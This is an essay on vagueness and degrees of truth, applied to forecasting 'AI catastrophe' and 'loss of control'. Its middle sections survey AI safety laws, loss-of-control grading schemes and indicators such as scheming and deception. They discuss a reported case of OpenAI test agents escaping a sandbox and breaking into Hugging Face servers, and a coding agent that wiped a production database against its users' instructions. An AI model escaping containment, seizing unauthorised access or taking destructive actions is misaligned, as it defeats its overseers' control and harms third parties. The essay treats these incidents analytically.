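Edgington compares the sorites with the preface paradox. A careful author believes every statement in her book, yet writes in the preface that some statement in it is bound to be false. This seems rational, even though the statements together imply that the book has no mistakes. A common explanation is that she is slightly less than certain of each statement and the small doubts add up. In 1966 the philosopher Ernest Adams made this exact by defining a statement's improbability as 1 minus its probability and showing that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. So a valid argument with ten premises, each with a probability of 0.9, can have a conclusion with a probability of 0.

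Verities obey the same laws as probabilities, so the same limit applies to them. In the earlier sorites series of 101 events, the degree falls by 0.01 at each step. We can write each premise as "it is not the case that this event is a catastrophe and the next one isn't". The part after "not the case that" has a verity of 0.01, the difference between the two events' verities, so the premise has a verity of 0.99. The shortfalls add up as they did with Łukasiewicz's conditional, and after 100 steps the argument no longer guarantees that the conclusion has a verity above 0.

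The figures are less neat if we write the premises with "if" and give "if A then B" the verity of B given A. The premise at the top of the series then has a verity of 0.99, but the premise that goes from two deaths to one has a verity of only 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. Edgington doesn't commit herself to that reading of "if".

Unlike Smith, Edgington can have both nearly true premises and classical logic. Every classical tautology has verity 1, every contradiction has verity 0, and every classically valid argument stays within the limit. Dorr lists her account of validity among several that degree theorists might adopt and comments "Wild!". A valid argument can lead from premises that are all nearly true to a conclusion that is wholly false, which is certainly odd. But anyone who reasons from many uncertain premises runs the same risk, and nobody takes that to be a reason to give up classical logic.

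The short version of the sorites raises a more serious problem. It replaces the 100 premises with a single general one, "whenever an event in the series is a catastrophe, so is the next". This premise is true to degree 0.99 on Łukasiewicz's rules but has verity 0 on Edgington's. There are 100 places where the catastrophes might stop, each with a verity of 0.01, and they exclude one another, so their verities add up to 1. Edgington, much like the supervaluationists, therefore has to accept that there is a cutoff but that it is at no particular place.

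Keefe objects that the general premise is as tempting as its instances, and that Edgington can't explain this by saying the premise is nearly true. Edgington answers that the long version of the sorites is basic and that we understand the general premise through its instances. Keefe doubts that people think this way. Nobody has ever considered the 237th premise on its own. We accept it because the difference seems too small to matter, and that reason supports the general premise directly. Keefe seems right, so Edgington needs another explanation of why the short sorites is persuasive.

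Keefe also doubts that verities are much of a guide to reasoning. She can usually tell by introspection how confident she is of a statement. But our inclination to believe a compound sentence can be a bad guide to its verity, as the general premise shows, and we often don't know the verities of its parts. This is a fair complaint about everyday reasoning, but it matters less to someone who has to resolve a forecast and has already published a curve, because they can calculate the verities.

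### Degrees as shares of acceptable lines

Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington does not say why verities should obey the laws of probability or what verities derive from. They propose that verities derive from how our concepts relate to one another, which they model as a kind of space.

A simpler answer builds on Fine's solution to his own problem, which considers how we could make vague words more precise. We could sharpen "pink" and "small" so that the blob was a clear case of both, but we could never do the same for "pink" and "red". So "pink and small" is indefinite for a small enough blob, while "pink and red" is false. This leads Fine to supervaluationism, which handles contradictions well. But it puts every sentence that is true on some sharpenings (ways of making the words completely precise) and false on others into one middle category, so outcomes B and C are classified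 the same way.

Williams credits the philosophers David Lewis and Hans Kamp with the idea of supervaluational degrees of truth, which made the middle category more informative. On their proposal, a statement's degree of truth is the share of acceptable sharpenings on which it is true. Linglib's *Kamp (1975): Two Theories about Adjectives* describes Kamp's version as having a partial model that leaves some cases open, a set of completions that settle them, and a probability measure over those completions.

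A sharpening of "catastrophe" is a minimum death toll. Suppose there are 100 acceptable minimums, distributed to match the curve: 30 at 30 deaths or fewer, 20 more up to 173, another 20 up to 1,000, and the last 30 between 1,000 and 100,000. Outcome C is a catastrophe under 70 of these minimums, so it is a catastrophe to degree 0.7. The event with 173 deaths and its twin are catastrophes under the same 50 minimums, so each is a catastrophe to degree 0.5. No event is both a catastrophe and not a catastrophe under the same minimum.

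Conditional verities now have a plain meaning too. If we suppose that outcome C counts as a catastrophe, we discard the 30 lines that exclude it. Outcome B is a catastrophe on 30 of the remaining 70, so its verity conditional on C is again 0.43.

This also explains why degrees of truth combine like probabilities. On any single line, every statement about which events are catastrophes is either true (1) or false (0), and the statements combine by classical logic. A statement's degree of truth is a weighted average of its 1s and 0s across the lines. Williams (2013) explains in *Probability and nonclassical logic* that such averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, are exactly the functions that obey the laws of probability.

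The share depends on how we weight the lines, though. Suppose every whole number from 1 to 100,000 were an acceptable line and each counted equally. An event with 1,000 deaths would then be a catastrophe on 1,000 of the 100,000 lines, or to degree 0.01. If the lines were instead spread evenly over the five orders of magnitude, the degree would be 0.6. To get 0.7, we had to place the lines to fit the curve. Kamp's measure allows any weights, and logic doesn't determine which to use.

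### How truth-functionalists reply

A truth-functionalist can appeal to Fermüller's view that "and" has more than one meaning, and use the strong conjunction for "it is and it is not a catastrophe" and the minimum for the twins. But nothing in the two sentences shows that "and" changes its meaning between them. We can pick the right rule only by noticing that the statements exclude each other in the first case and must be equally true in the second. A theory that needs this information to choose a rule loses most of what made truth-functionality attractive.

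A better reply is to deny that contradictions about borderline cases must be wholly false. People do say "it is and it isn't", and van Tiel (2019) notes in *‘The case against fuzzy logic revisited’ revisited* that people sometimes judge "the circle is big and not big" to be true of a borderline big circle. If "big" applies to the circle to degree 0.6, the minimum rule gives this sentence a truth value of 0.4, while Edgington has to give it 0.

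However, the judgements have other explanations. In *Pragmatic interpretation of vague expressions*, Cobreros, Égré and colleagues defend a pragmatic account, which appeals to how listeners interpret what a speaker is likely to mean. They also discuss a rival account based on fuzzy logic, but it is little help to someone defending the plain minimum rule, because it treats "and" and "or" as intensional, so that the value of a compound depends on more than the degrees its parts actually have.

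Someone who is happy to say that the 173 deaths both are and aren't a catastrophe would probably still reject two results of the minimum rule. The rule makes "exactly one of these identical events is a catastrophe" half true, and it gives a degree of truth of 0.3 to the claim that 30 deaths are a catastrophe and 1,000 are not.

Edgington's theory also has an awkward result. It gives "The event is a catastrophe or it is not" a verity of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1, although neither half is more than half true. Oms (2010) describes two intuitions that clash here. The penumbral intuition is that some sentences of this kind seem almost true by definition. The truth-functional intuition, which the philosopher Jamie Tappenden sides with, is that they should have no truth value when their parts have none. Fine's opponents therefore have some intuitive support too. But the examples with two events seem to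 matter more for forecasting, where a question may well require a count of catastrophes, and they favour Edgington.

### What sets these degrees apart from credences?

Edgington calls verities degrees of closeness to clear truth rather than degrees of truth. Keefe has asked why the conclusion of a sorites is false if truth isn't what decreases along the series. Edgington has also suggested that her theory and classical semantics describe the same phenomenon without competing. *Verities and truth-values*, a chapter on her theory, rejects this suggestion because classical semantics is incompatible with plausible principles about how the two are related.

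The theory's main strength, that verities obey the laws of probability, creates a further difficulty, because rational credences obey them too. In Williams's account of the classical case, a rational credence is an average of 1s and 0s over the ways the world might be, weighted by how likely each one is. On the Kamp and Lewis proposal, a verity is calculated in the same way, but over the places where the line might go.

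An epistemicist could therefore accept all of Edgington's figures and read them as credences. A figure of 0.7 would then be how confident we should be that the hidden boundary of "catastrophe" lies at 1,000 deaths or below. He could not read degrees that follow the minimum rule this way, because that rule can give a contradiction a degree of 0.5, and the laws of probability forbid such a credence. Since Edgington's degrees combine like probabilities, her view differs from his only in what the numbers mean. When she supposes that 173 deaths count as a catastrophe, she is supposing that we decide to use the word that way, whereas the epistemicist is supposing that the boundary already lies at 173 deaths or below.

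## The view that harm has degrees but truth does not

A defender of bivalence can do without the 0.7, so she doesn't have to explain what it means. Outcome C kills 1,000 people and outcome D kills 100,000, and these death tolls already show how bad each outcome is. On this view, harm has degrees but truth does not. Whether to call outcome C a catastrophe is a choice about a word, which people can settle by convention or leave open.

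The case for this view is strongest when someone has to act on a forecast. A hospital planner needs to know how many people may be hurt, and an insurer needs to know what the damage may cost. Both would learn more from those figures than from a degree of truth. Journalists and officials can check a death toll, but it's hard to see how anyone could check whether a degree of truth of 0.7 should have been 0.6. The view also keeps classical logic, so nobody has to choose a rule for "and" or estimate a conditional verity.

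A question writer can apply this view by fixing a threshold, sorting events into grades of severity, or dropping the vague word and asking for a number.

### Thresholds in two laws and a tournament

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

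The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds as California's law. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only to incidents in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final amendment, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, aligned some key definitions with California's. The act takes effect in January 2027.

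The number 50 is arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysed, had "more than 100 people" in the same place. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would make developers report events that cause 10 or more deaths or $100 million in damage, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population.

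The table applies these thresholds to the invented outcomes, counting deaths only.

| Threshold | B (30 deaths) | C (1,000 deaths) | D (100,000 deaths) | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 deaths (Kill Switch bill) | yes | yes | yes | 0.10 |
| More than 50 (California and New York) | no | yes | yes | 0.04 |
| More than 100 (earlier California draft) | no | yes | yes | 0.04 |
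| More than 10 per cent of humanity (tournament) | no | no | no | 0 |

None of these answers requires a theory of vagueness. But no threshold in the table separates C from D, although D kills a hundred times as many people.

The numbers also make only part of each law precise. "Foreseeable", "material", "serious injury" and "meaningful human oversight" all have borderline cases. Suppose outcome C was a terrorist attack and the attackers got some of their technical advice from a chatbot. Everyone could agree on the 1,000 deaths and the exact advice and still not know whether the model "materially contributed".

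### Apollo's grades for loss of control

A scale with several grades can distinguish more outcomes than a single threshold can. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose such a scale for loss of control in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". These definitions can conflict. In one case they cite, a coding system wiped a production database after its users had told it to change nothing. This was a loss of control on a broad reading of the European wording, because the users could not reliably direct the system, but not on the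 report's wording, because they regained control easily.

They therefore reviewed 130 works to see which events researchers have in mind when they write about the subject. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its cost. They sorted events into three grades by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

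- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain, such as an AI agent that buys something after its user asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of maximum severity that are permanent, above all human extinction.

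None of the 12 scenarios is a Deviation.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |
| Pandemic that kills 25 to 35 per cent of humanity | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| Economic collapse on the scale of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| Security system that paralyses US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
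| Conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| Rolling blackouts in the United States and Europe | $2.26 trillion | Bounded |
| Email assistant that makes its users more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | Bounded |
| Theft by an AI system that copies itself | $3 billion | Bounded |

The border between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. But the assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so they could have defended a much lower border. The upper border is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.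 They found no numerical definition of that and call this border illustrative.

They don't intend any of the scheme's borders to be exact, and they expect later research to add finer grades. They acknowledge that economic cost may not be the best proxy for severity and persistence, and that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is easy to calculate. They left out humanity's gradual loss of power because its outcome is too uncertain to price.

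They also used a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence, which seems to me a more serious limitation than they suggest. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on the diagonal of their chart, and the chart can't show how to grade an event that is severe but brief, or mild but impossible to stop.

The grades also depend on the dollar value assigned to a life. For the worst pandemic, Stix and colleagues assumed $50,000 per death. If deaths are the only cost, outcome C then costs $50 million and is a Deviation, while outcome D costs $5 billion and passes the threshold for Bounded loss of control. If each life is valued at $10 million instead, the same outcome C costs $10 billion and also passes that threshold.

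### Warning levels from the Institute for Security and Technology

The levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* look similar but measure something else. The institute, a think tank, defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. It lists seven indicators of that risk: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

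At Level 0, nobody has observed any of the indicators. At Level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in deployed systems, and Level 3 means the incidents form a consistent pattern. Level 4 requires widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed fundamentally, corrections don't work and there is harm at scale.

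The institute's levels are alarm levels for the whole field. A run of minor incidents can raise the level from 2 to 3 even if none is worse than the last. Apollo's grades measure how bad an event is, but the institute's levels mostly measure how much evidence suggests that worse events may be coming. Neither measures how true it is that people have lost control.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

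In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and accessed credentials and some internal data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes "limited monetary harm and no physical injury". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself.

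Stix and colleagues published their grades eight months before the intrusion, but their criteria point to Deviation. Losses of $1.4 billion would hardly count as limited, and the victim stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Since they reserve "loss of control" for the two higher grades, the intrusion would not be a loss of control, though they allow that some contained Deviations may be early warnings of one.

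Many other people did use the phrase. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered the incident the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* calls it the most serious documented case to date. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, spoke to the news site Mission Local about preventing "these sort of loss-of-control incidents".

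Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's emergency services office, told Mission Local that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His statement doesn't settle whether anyone had lost control, because the New York act makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Arnold and Llerena note that California defines reportable incidents identically. They also think "loss of control" is hard to define and arguably doesn't apply to this case. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the hack the most severe activity of its kind it has identified from its models and attributes it to "misaligned strategies".

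Assigning a warning level is no easier. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the intrusion matches two of the seven indicators, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. It would qualify for Level 4 if measurable harm were enough, but not if a single case also had to show three indicators.

This gives some support to the view that only harm has degrees. People who disagree about whether to call the intrusion a loss of control can all accept that the agents reached 41 servers and injured nobody. Readers would have learned more from a report of those consequences than from a yes, a no or a 0.4.

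### A grade of severity is not a degree of truth

Apollo's two higher grades differ in harm, but not in how truly the phrase "loss of control" applies. Human extinction is far worse than a season of blackouts, yet Stix and colleagues count both as loss of control without qualification. They exclude Deviations rather than treating them as partly loss of control. A defender of bivalence can therefore accept all their grades, and "this event was a Bounded loss of control" can be simply true or false.

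The grades also can't be used as degrees of truth in a calculation. The scheme ranks Strict above Bounded and Bounded above Deviation, but it doesn't define how far apart they are, so averaging them makes no sense. Scoring Deviation as 0, Bounded as 0.5 and Strict as 1 would imply that a blackout is half a loss of control.

But grading doesn't get rid of vagueness. The verbal definitions distinguish a Deviation, which is "relatively easy" to contain, from a Bounded loss of control, which is "difficult" to contain. That border is open to a sorites argument that adds one hour of containment work at a time. The dollar border is sharp but stipulated. A loss of $1.39 billion is a Deviation and a loss of $1.41 billion is not, although nobody thinks the extra $20 million changes the nature of the event.

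A three-grade scale has two such borders, one more than a yes-or-no question. But a mistake at a border usually matters less on the three-grade scale, because it moves an event into the neighbouring grade instead of from one end of the scale to the other. This advantage is small in Apollo's case, since the lower border is also the line between loss of control and no loss of control.

### Forecasting the number of deaths

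A numeric question, such as "How many people will AI-caused events kill by 2035?", removes the borders. Forecasters give a probability for each possible death toll. In the running example, they give 0.90 to no deaths, 0.06 to 30, 0.03 to 1,000 and 0.01 to 100,000.

A platform can score such a forecast with the continuous ranked probability score. For a death toll, this is the sum of the Brier scores on every question of the form "Will more than y people die?", starting from y = 0. If X is the uncertain toll and x is the actual one, each question contributes (P(X > y) − 1)² when x is above y and P(X > y)² when it isn't. For continuous quantities, such as costs, an integral replaces the sum. A lower score is better, as with the Brier score.

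Suppose that outcome C occurs, with its 1,000 deaths.

| Values of y | Number of questions | Forecast of yes | Answer | Brier score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 30 | 0.10 | yes | 0.81 | 24.30 |
| 30 to 999 | 970 | 0.04 | yes | 0.9216 | 893.95 |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 99,000 | 0.01 | no | 0.0001 | 9.90 |

Her score is 24.30 + 893.95 + 9.90 = 928.15 deaths. A forecaster who had been certain that nobody would die would score 1,000, the size of his error. The score is proper because an honest distribution gives the best expected Brier score on each of these questions, and so the best expected total.

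This method solves the problem of the two forecasters who agreed on the chance of every outcome but published 0.04 and 0.01 because they understood "catastrophe" differently. On a numeric question, they would submit the same distribution and get the same score. Readers can then apply whatever threshold they prefer. In this case, the distribution gives a probability of 0.04 for more than 50 deaths (the California figure) and 0.10 for 10 or more (the Kill Switch figure).

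The word "AI-caused" is still vague, so a numeric question can have borderline deaths even if it has no borderline catastrophes. If outcome D occurred, the same forecast would score about 97,948, more than a hundred times as bad as its score for outcome C, and one such question could outweigh all the others in a tournament. A platform could instead add one to the death toll, so that zero deaths has a logarithm, and score forecasts on the logarithm. The forecast would then score 2.60 if C occurred and 4.56 if D did. Choosing between these scales means deciding how much an error of 1,000 deaths should count when the toll is already very high, which is at least a question about forecasting rather than about the meaning of "catastrophe".

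### Truth stops at 1, but harm does not

A degree of truth can't rise above 1, however many people die. This matters if we judge how much is at stake by the expected truth value, which is the average of the degrees of truth weighted by the probability of each outcome. The table compares this value with the expected number of deaths.

| Outcome | Probability | Expected deaths | Share | Expected truth value | Share |
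|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.06 | 1.8 | 0.2% | 0.018 | 37% |
| C | 0.03 | 30 | 2.9% | 0.021 | 43% |
| D | 0.01 | 1,000 | 96.9% | 0.010 | 20% |
| Total | 0.10 | 1,031.8 | 100% | 0.049 | 100% |

Outcome D accounts for about 97 per cent of the expected deaths but only about 20 per cent of the expected truth value.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures. The first would replace outcome D with one in which nobody dies, and the second would do the same for outcome B. The first saves 1,000 lives in expectation and the second saves 1.8. But the first lowers the expected truth value of "there will be an AI catastrophe" by 0.010, and the second lowers it by 0.018. A minister who wanted to make that sentence as untrue as possible would choose the second measure, and about 998 more people would die in expectation. She would make the same choice even if outcome D killed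 a billion people.

This is a strong argument against using degrees of truth to set priorities, but it doesn't show that truth has no degrees. Degree theorists don't claim that 0.7 measures how bad outcome C is. Thresholds also have the same defect. If a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths, preventing outcome C lowers the probability of a yes from 0.04 to 0.01, while preventing outcome D lowers it only to 0.03, although D accounts for 33 times as many expected deaths as C. So the argument favours numeric questions over any question about whether there will be a "catastrophe", including those that allow fractional answers.

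Expected deaths also have a weakness, because they depend almost entirely on the rarest outcome. If the forecaster halves her probability for outcome D to 0.005 and adds the difference to outcome A, the expected deaths fall from about 1,032 to 532, while the expected truth value falls only from 0.049 to 0.044. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of D is 0.01 or 0.005.

### Some concepts have no agreed unit

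The degree theorist's best reply is that numeric questions work for "catastrophe" because people can count deaths, but there is no agreed unit for control. Cost is a poor substitute. The email assistant in Apollo's list is a Bounded loss of control because it raises medical costs by $6.32 billion a year, though its makers could presumably change the software once they noticed the problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did far less financial damage and rank a grade lower on Apollo's criteria. Yet most people would surely say that OpenAI lost more control over its agents than the email assistant's makers lost over the assistant. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The harm would then have been greater even if people had lost no more control.

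Someone who wants to avoid degrees of truth can answer by asking how many hours passed before the operators regained control, what share of their stop commands failed, and how many outside machines the system reached. People who disagree about the phrase could agree on these numbers, and forecasters could give a distribution for each.

But the question writer has to think of the right quantities in advance. Probably no one in 2025 would have asked how many of another company's production servers an escaped agent would control. And a reader who wants a single answer about loss of control still has to decide how to weigh hours against machines. Counting doesn't supply those weights, so choosing them takes the same sort of judgement as choosing a membership function. The defender of bivalence can call the result an index of lost control instead of a degree of truth, and let it keep rising after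 the phrase "loss of control" clearly applies.

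## The view that belief in a vague forecast is its expected degree of truth

A forecaster can avoid the word "catastrophe" by answering a numeric question. If she has to forecast a catastrophe anyway, and truth comes in degrees, she has to account for both her uncertainty about which of the four outcomes will happen and the fact that two of them are borderline cases. In papers from 2010 and 2014, Smith proposed that the forecaster should account for both by setting her degree of belief that there will be an AI catastrophe to the degree of truth she expects that statement to have.

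### Probability times degree of truth

Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, sets out Smith's formula before criticising it. Suppose there are n possible outcomes, w₁ to wₙ. P(wᵢ) is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome, and S(wᵢ) is the degree to which the statement S would be true in it. Her degree of belief in S is then

P(w₁) × S(w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × S(wₙ)

This is the expected truth value, which gives the earlier figure of 0.049 for the running example:

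0.90 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.049

No event in the table has a probability of 0.049, but the figure can also be derived from the 100 acceptable minimum death tolls that matched the curve for "catastrophe". A forecaster who used each in turn as a sharp line would say 0.10 for 30 of them, 0.04 for 40 and 0.01 for the other 30. Her 100 forecasts would average 0.049.

The formula has two limiting cases. If nothing is borderline, every degree of truth is 0 or 1 and the sum is an ordinary probability. For "an AI-caused event will kill at least 1,000 people", that probability is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. If nothing is uncertain, one outcome has probability 1 and the degree of belief equals the forecast's degree of truth in that outcome. Someone who knows that outcome C has happened therefore believes the forecast to degree 0.7.

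In that second case, Smith's degrees of belief can break the laws of probability. He uses the minimum rule for "and", so someone who knows that C has happened should believe to degree 0.3, not 0, that it both was and was not a catastrophe. Today's forecaster, who doesn't yet know the outcome, should believe to degree 0.06 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.027 that there both will and won't be a catastrophe.

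This result doesn't follow from the formula alone. A forecaster who uses Edgington's verities gets 0 for the contradiction, because verities obey the laws of probability and so does any average of them. She still gets 0.049 for the original question, which contains no "and".

### One tendency to act, or two kinds of belief?

Smith bases his argument for a single number on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that a degree of belief in P is the strength of a person's tendency to act as if P. In Smith's example, someone is unsure whether a dog called Fido is dangerous, partly because she knows little about him and partly because "dangerous" is vague. But when he barks, she will do one particular thing, since "one cannot both back away slowly and run screaming". Smith infers that her tendency to act as if Fido is dangerous has only one strength, whatever the sources of her uncertainty, and so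 she has only one degree of belief. He adds that otherwise we could never know, even roughly, how strongly someone believes something.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks that there are two kinds of partial belief. *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane's review of Schiffer's book *The Things We Mean*, explains the difference with two coins. If both are fair, we should believe to degree 0.5 that coin A will land heads, to degree 0.5 that coin B will land tails, and to degree 0.25 that both will happen. Suppose instead that coin A is borderline shiny and coin B is borderline old, and that after inspecting them we half-believe that A is shiny and half-believe that B is old. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe the conjunction as well. Schiffer concludes that "vagueness-related partial belief" follows different rules from the "standard partial belief" we have about coin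 tosses. The vagueness-related kind is a state of ambivalence in which we feel pulled both ways without thinking that the truth definitely lies on one side.

Schiffer's method gives the forecaster four numbers. Outcomes A and D are clear cases, so their probabilities count as standard belief. For B and C, she divides each outcome's probability between the answers according to how strongly she would believe each answer if she knew that outcome had happened.

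| Kind of partial belief | "There will be a catastrophe" | "There will not be a catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Vagueness-related | 0.06 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.039 | 0.06 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.051 |

The four numbers add up to 1, as Schiffer requires. Smith's 0.049 is the total of the middle column. The table also shows that about four-fifths of this total comes from borderline outcomes, which can't be seen from the total alone.

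Schiffer's rules fail when a question joins two statements, because the resulting beliefs need not add up to 1. If the statements are independent, he multiplies the standard beliefs but takes the smaller of the vagueness-related ones. MacFarlane gives a case about whether one person is bald and another is tall in which the four numbers add up to 0.97. This also happens in the running example if the forecaster gives the same four probabilities for the following decade and treats the two decades as independent. For "there will be a catastrophe in both decades", the rules give her standard beliefs of 0.0001 for and 0.99 against, and vagueness-related beliefs of 0.039 for and 0.051 against, which add up to 1.0801.

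Smith's formula avoids this problem because it calculates the degree of truth for each of the 16 possible pairs of outcomes before averaging. The belief in "both decades" comes to 0.00367 and in its negation to 0.99633. The same calculation can also separate the two kinds of belief. Of the 0.00367, 0.0001 comes from the pair in which D happens twice, and the rest comes from borderline pairs. So the inconsistency isn't a reason to give up the distinction. MacFarlane himself finds the idea of two dimensions of partial belief intuitively compelling, though he thinks Schiffer has only hinted at the rules.

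Smith's remaining argument, from action, seems weaker than it first appears. Keefe points out that a single action can result from more than one tendency. An investor's decision to make a single purchase, for example, may depend on both the expected return and the risk. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) similarly argues against Smith that two rational people can have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief and still make different decisions.

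Suppose one official knows that outcome C has happened, while another knows only that either A or D has, and gives D a probability of 0.7. By Smith's formula, both believe to degree 0.7 that there was a catastrophe. The second official should be willing to pay for an investigation before she responds, while the first has nothing left to find out. Smith could reply that their different decisions are explained by differences in their other beliefs, such as how likely it is that 100,000 people have died. That seems right, so the case doesn't prove that anyone has two degrees of belief in one sentence. But it does show that we may learn little about what a person will do from her overall degree of belief in a vague sentence, and Smith's argument relied on a close connection between belief and action.

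### Bob, Cam and the height of Tek

Keefe's main objection is that Smith's formula makes people agree when they needn't. Suppose Tek is borderline tall, and Bob and Cam are both looking at him and know his exact height. If forced to draw a line for "tall", Bob would draw it lower than Cam would, and he is a little more inclined to call Tek tall. It is natural to say that Bob believes "Tek is tall" to a higher degree than Cam does.

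This is impossible under the formula. Bob and Cam have ruled out every possibility except the actual one, so each gives it probability 1. The formula multiplies 1 by the degree to which "Tek is tall" is true. If that degree is 0.4, both must believe that Tek is tall to degree 0.4, and so must everyone else who knows Tek's height.

A referee suggested to Keefe that this objection would count equally against ordinary probability theory, which also uses objective truth values, since whether a coin lands heads in a given possibility isn't up to the believer either. Keefe replies that people can still disagree about the coin because they can give different probabilities to the possibilities. When everyone knows the facts and only vagueness remains, the probabilities are all 1 or 0, and the formula contains nothing for people to disagree about. To represent Bob's state of mind, she says, we would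 have to use the degree to which he judges the statement to be true, not the degree to which it is true.

This is a good objection if the formula describes the beliefs people actually have, but less clearly so if it describes the beliefs they should have. Two people who have seen the same evidence may give different probabilities of rain, and we don't reject a theory of rational belief because one of them is unreasonable. But it would be odd to call Bob or Cam unreasonable, since they know everything there is to know about Tek's height and neither seems to misuse the word "tall".

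### Uncertainty about the degree itself

Smith could reply that Bob and Cam know Tek's height but not the degree to which it is true that he is tall. If Bob thinks degrees of 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely, and Cam thinks 0.2 and 0.4 equally likely, their expected truth values are 0.5 and 0.3. The formula stays the same, but the possibilities it averages over now differ in where the curve for "tall" runs as well as in how tall Tek is.

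MacFarlane's *Fuzzy Epistemicism* (2010) provides a framework for this reply. Most writers on vagueness assume that degrees of truth and epistemicism are rivals, since either would make the other unnecessary. MacFarlane argues that someone who accepts a form of epistemicism can still have reason to adopt many truth values, and that the combined view has advantages over either view alone. On such a view, there can be a fact about how true it is that Tek is tall, and people may not know it.

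The reply explains how Bob and Cam can differ, but it requires a hidden curve that assigns exactly 0.7 to 1,000 deaths, although nobody could ever find this out. People turn to degrees of truth largely to avoid a hidden cutoff for "catastrophe", and a hidden curve seems no easier to believe in. It also fits badly with Smith's own view that a vague word has many acceptable curves. If the curves that give Tek 0.5 and 0.3 are both acceptable, there is no correct degree for Bob and Cam to be uncertain about.

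MacFarlane has since developed a different view, which may suit Bob and Cam better. He explains in *Papers*, an annotated list of his publications, that he now treats vagueness as literally indecision about where to draw lines. On this view, beliefs about borderline cases involve plans for using a word as well as estimates of the facts, so Bob and Cam could plan to use "tall" differently without either being wrong about anything.

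A forecaster can be uncertain about the degree simply because the resolver hasn't said which curve she will use. If he thinks she is equally likely to resolve outcome C at 0.7 or at 0.9, his expected verdict for C is 0.8, and his forecast rises from 0.049 to 0.052. This uncertainty doesn't require a hidden fact about English. Once the resolver has published a curve that gives C 0.7, Bob and Cam should both expect a verdict of 0.7 if C happens, however readily each would apply the word. But an expected verdict is a belief about what the resolver will announce, and Bob may still think that 0.7 is too low.

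### Keefe's alternative

Keefe thinks we should stop expecting a theory of vagueness to describe what people believe about borderline cases, or even what they should believe, and she doesn't propose a better formula. A person who recognises a borderline case may not believe that the word applies, may partly believe it, or may be uncertain in a way that is hard to represent with a number. She believes it to some fairly exact degree only in some cases. If asked whether Tek is tall, people may say that he is "tallish", that he neither is nor isn't, or that they don't know, and an exact degree of belief may be a poor way to represent any of these answers.

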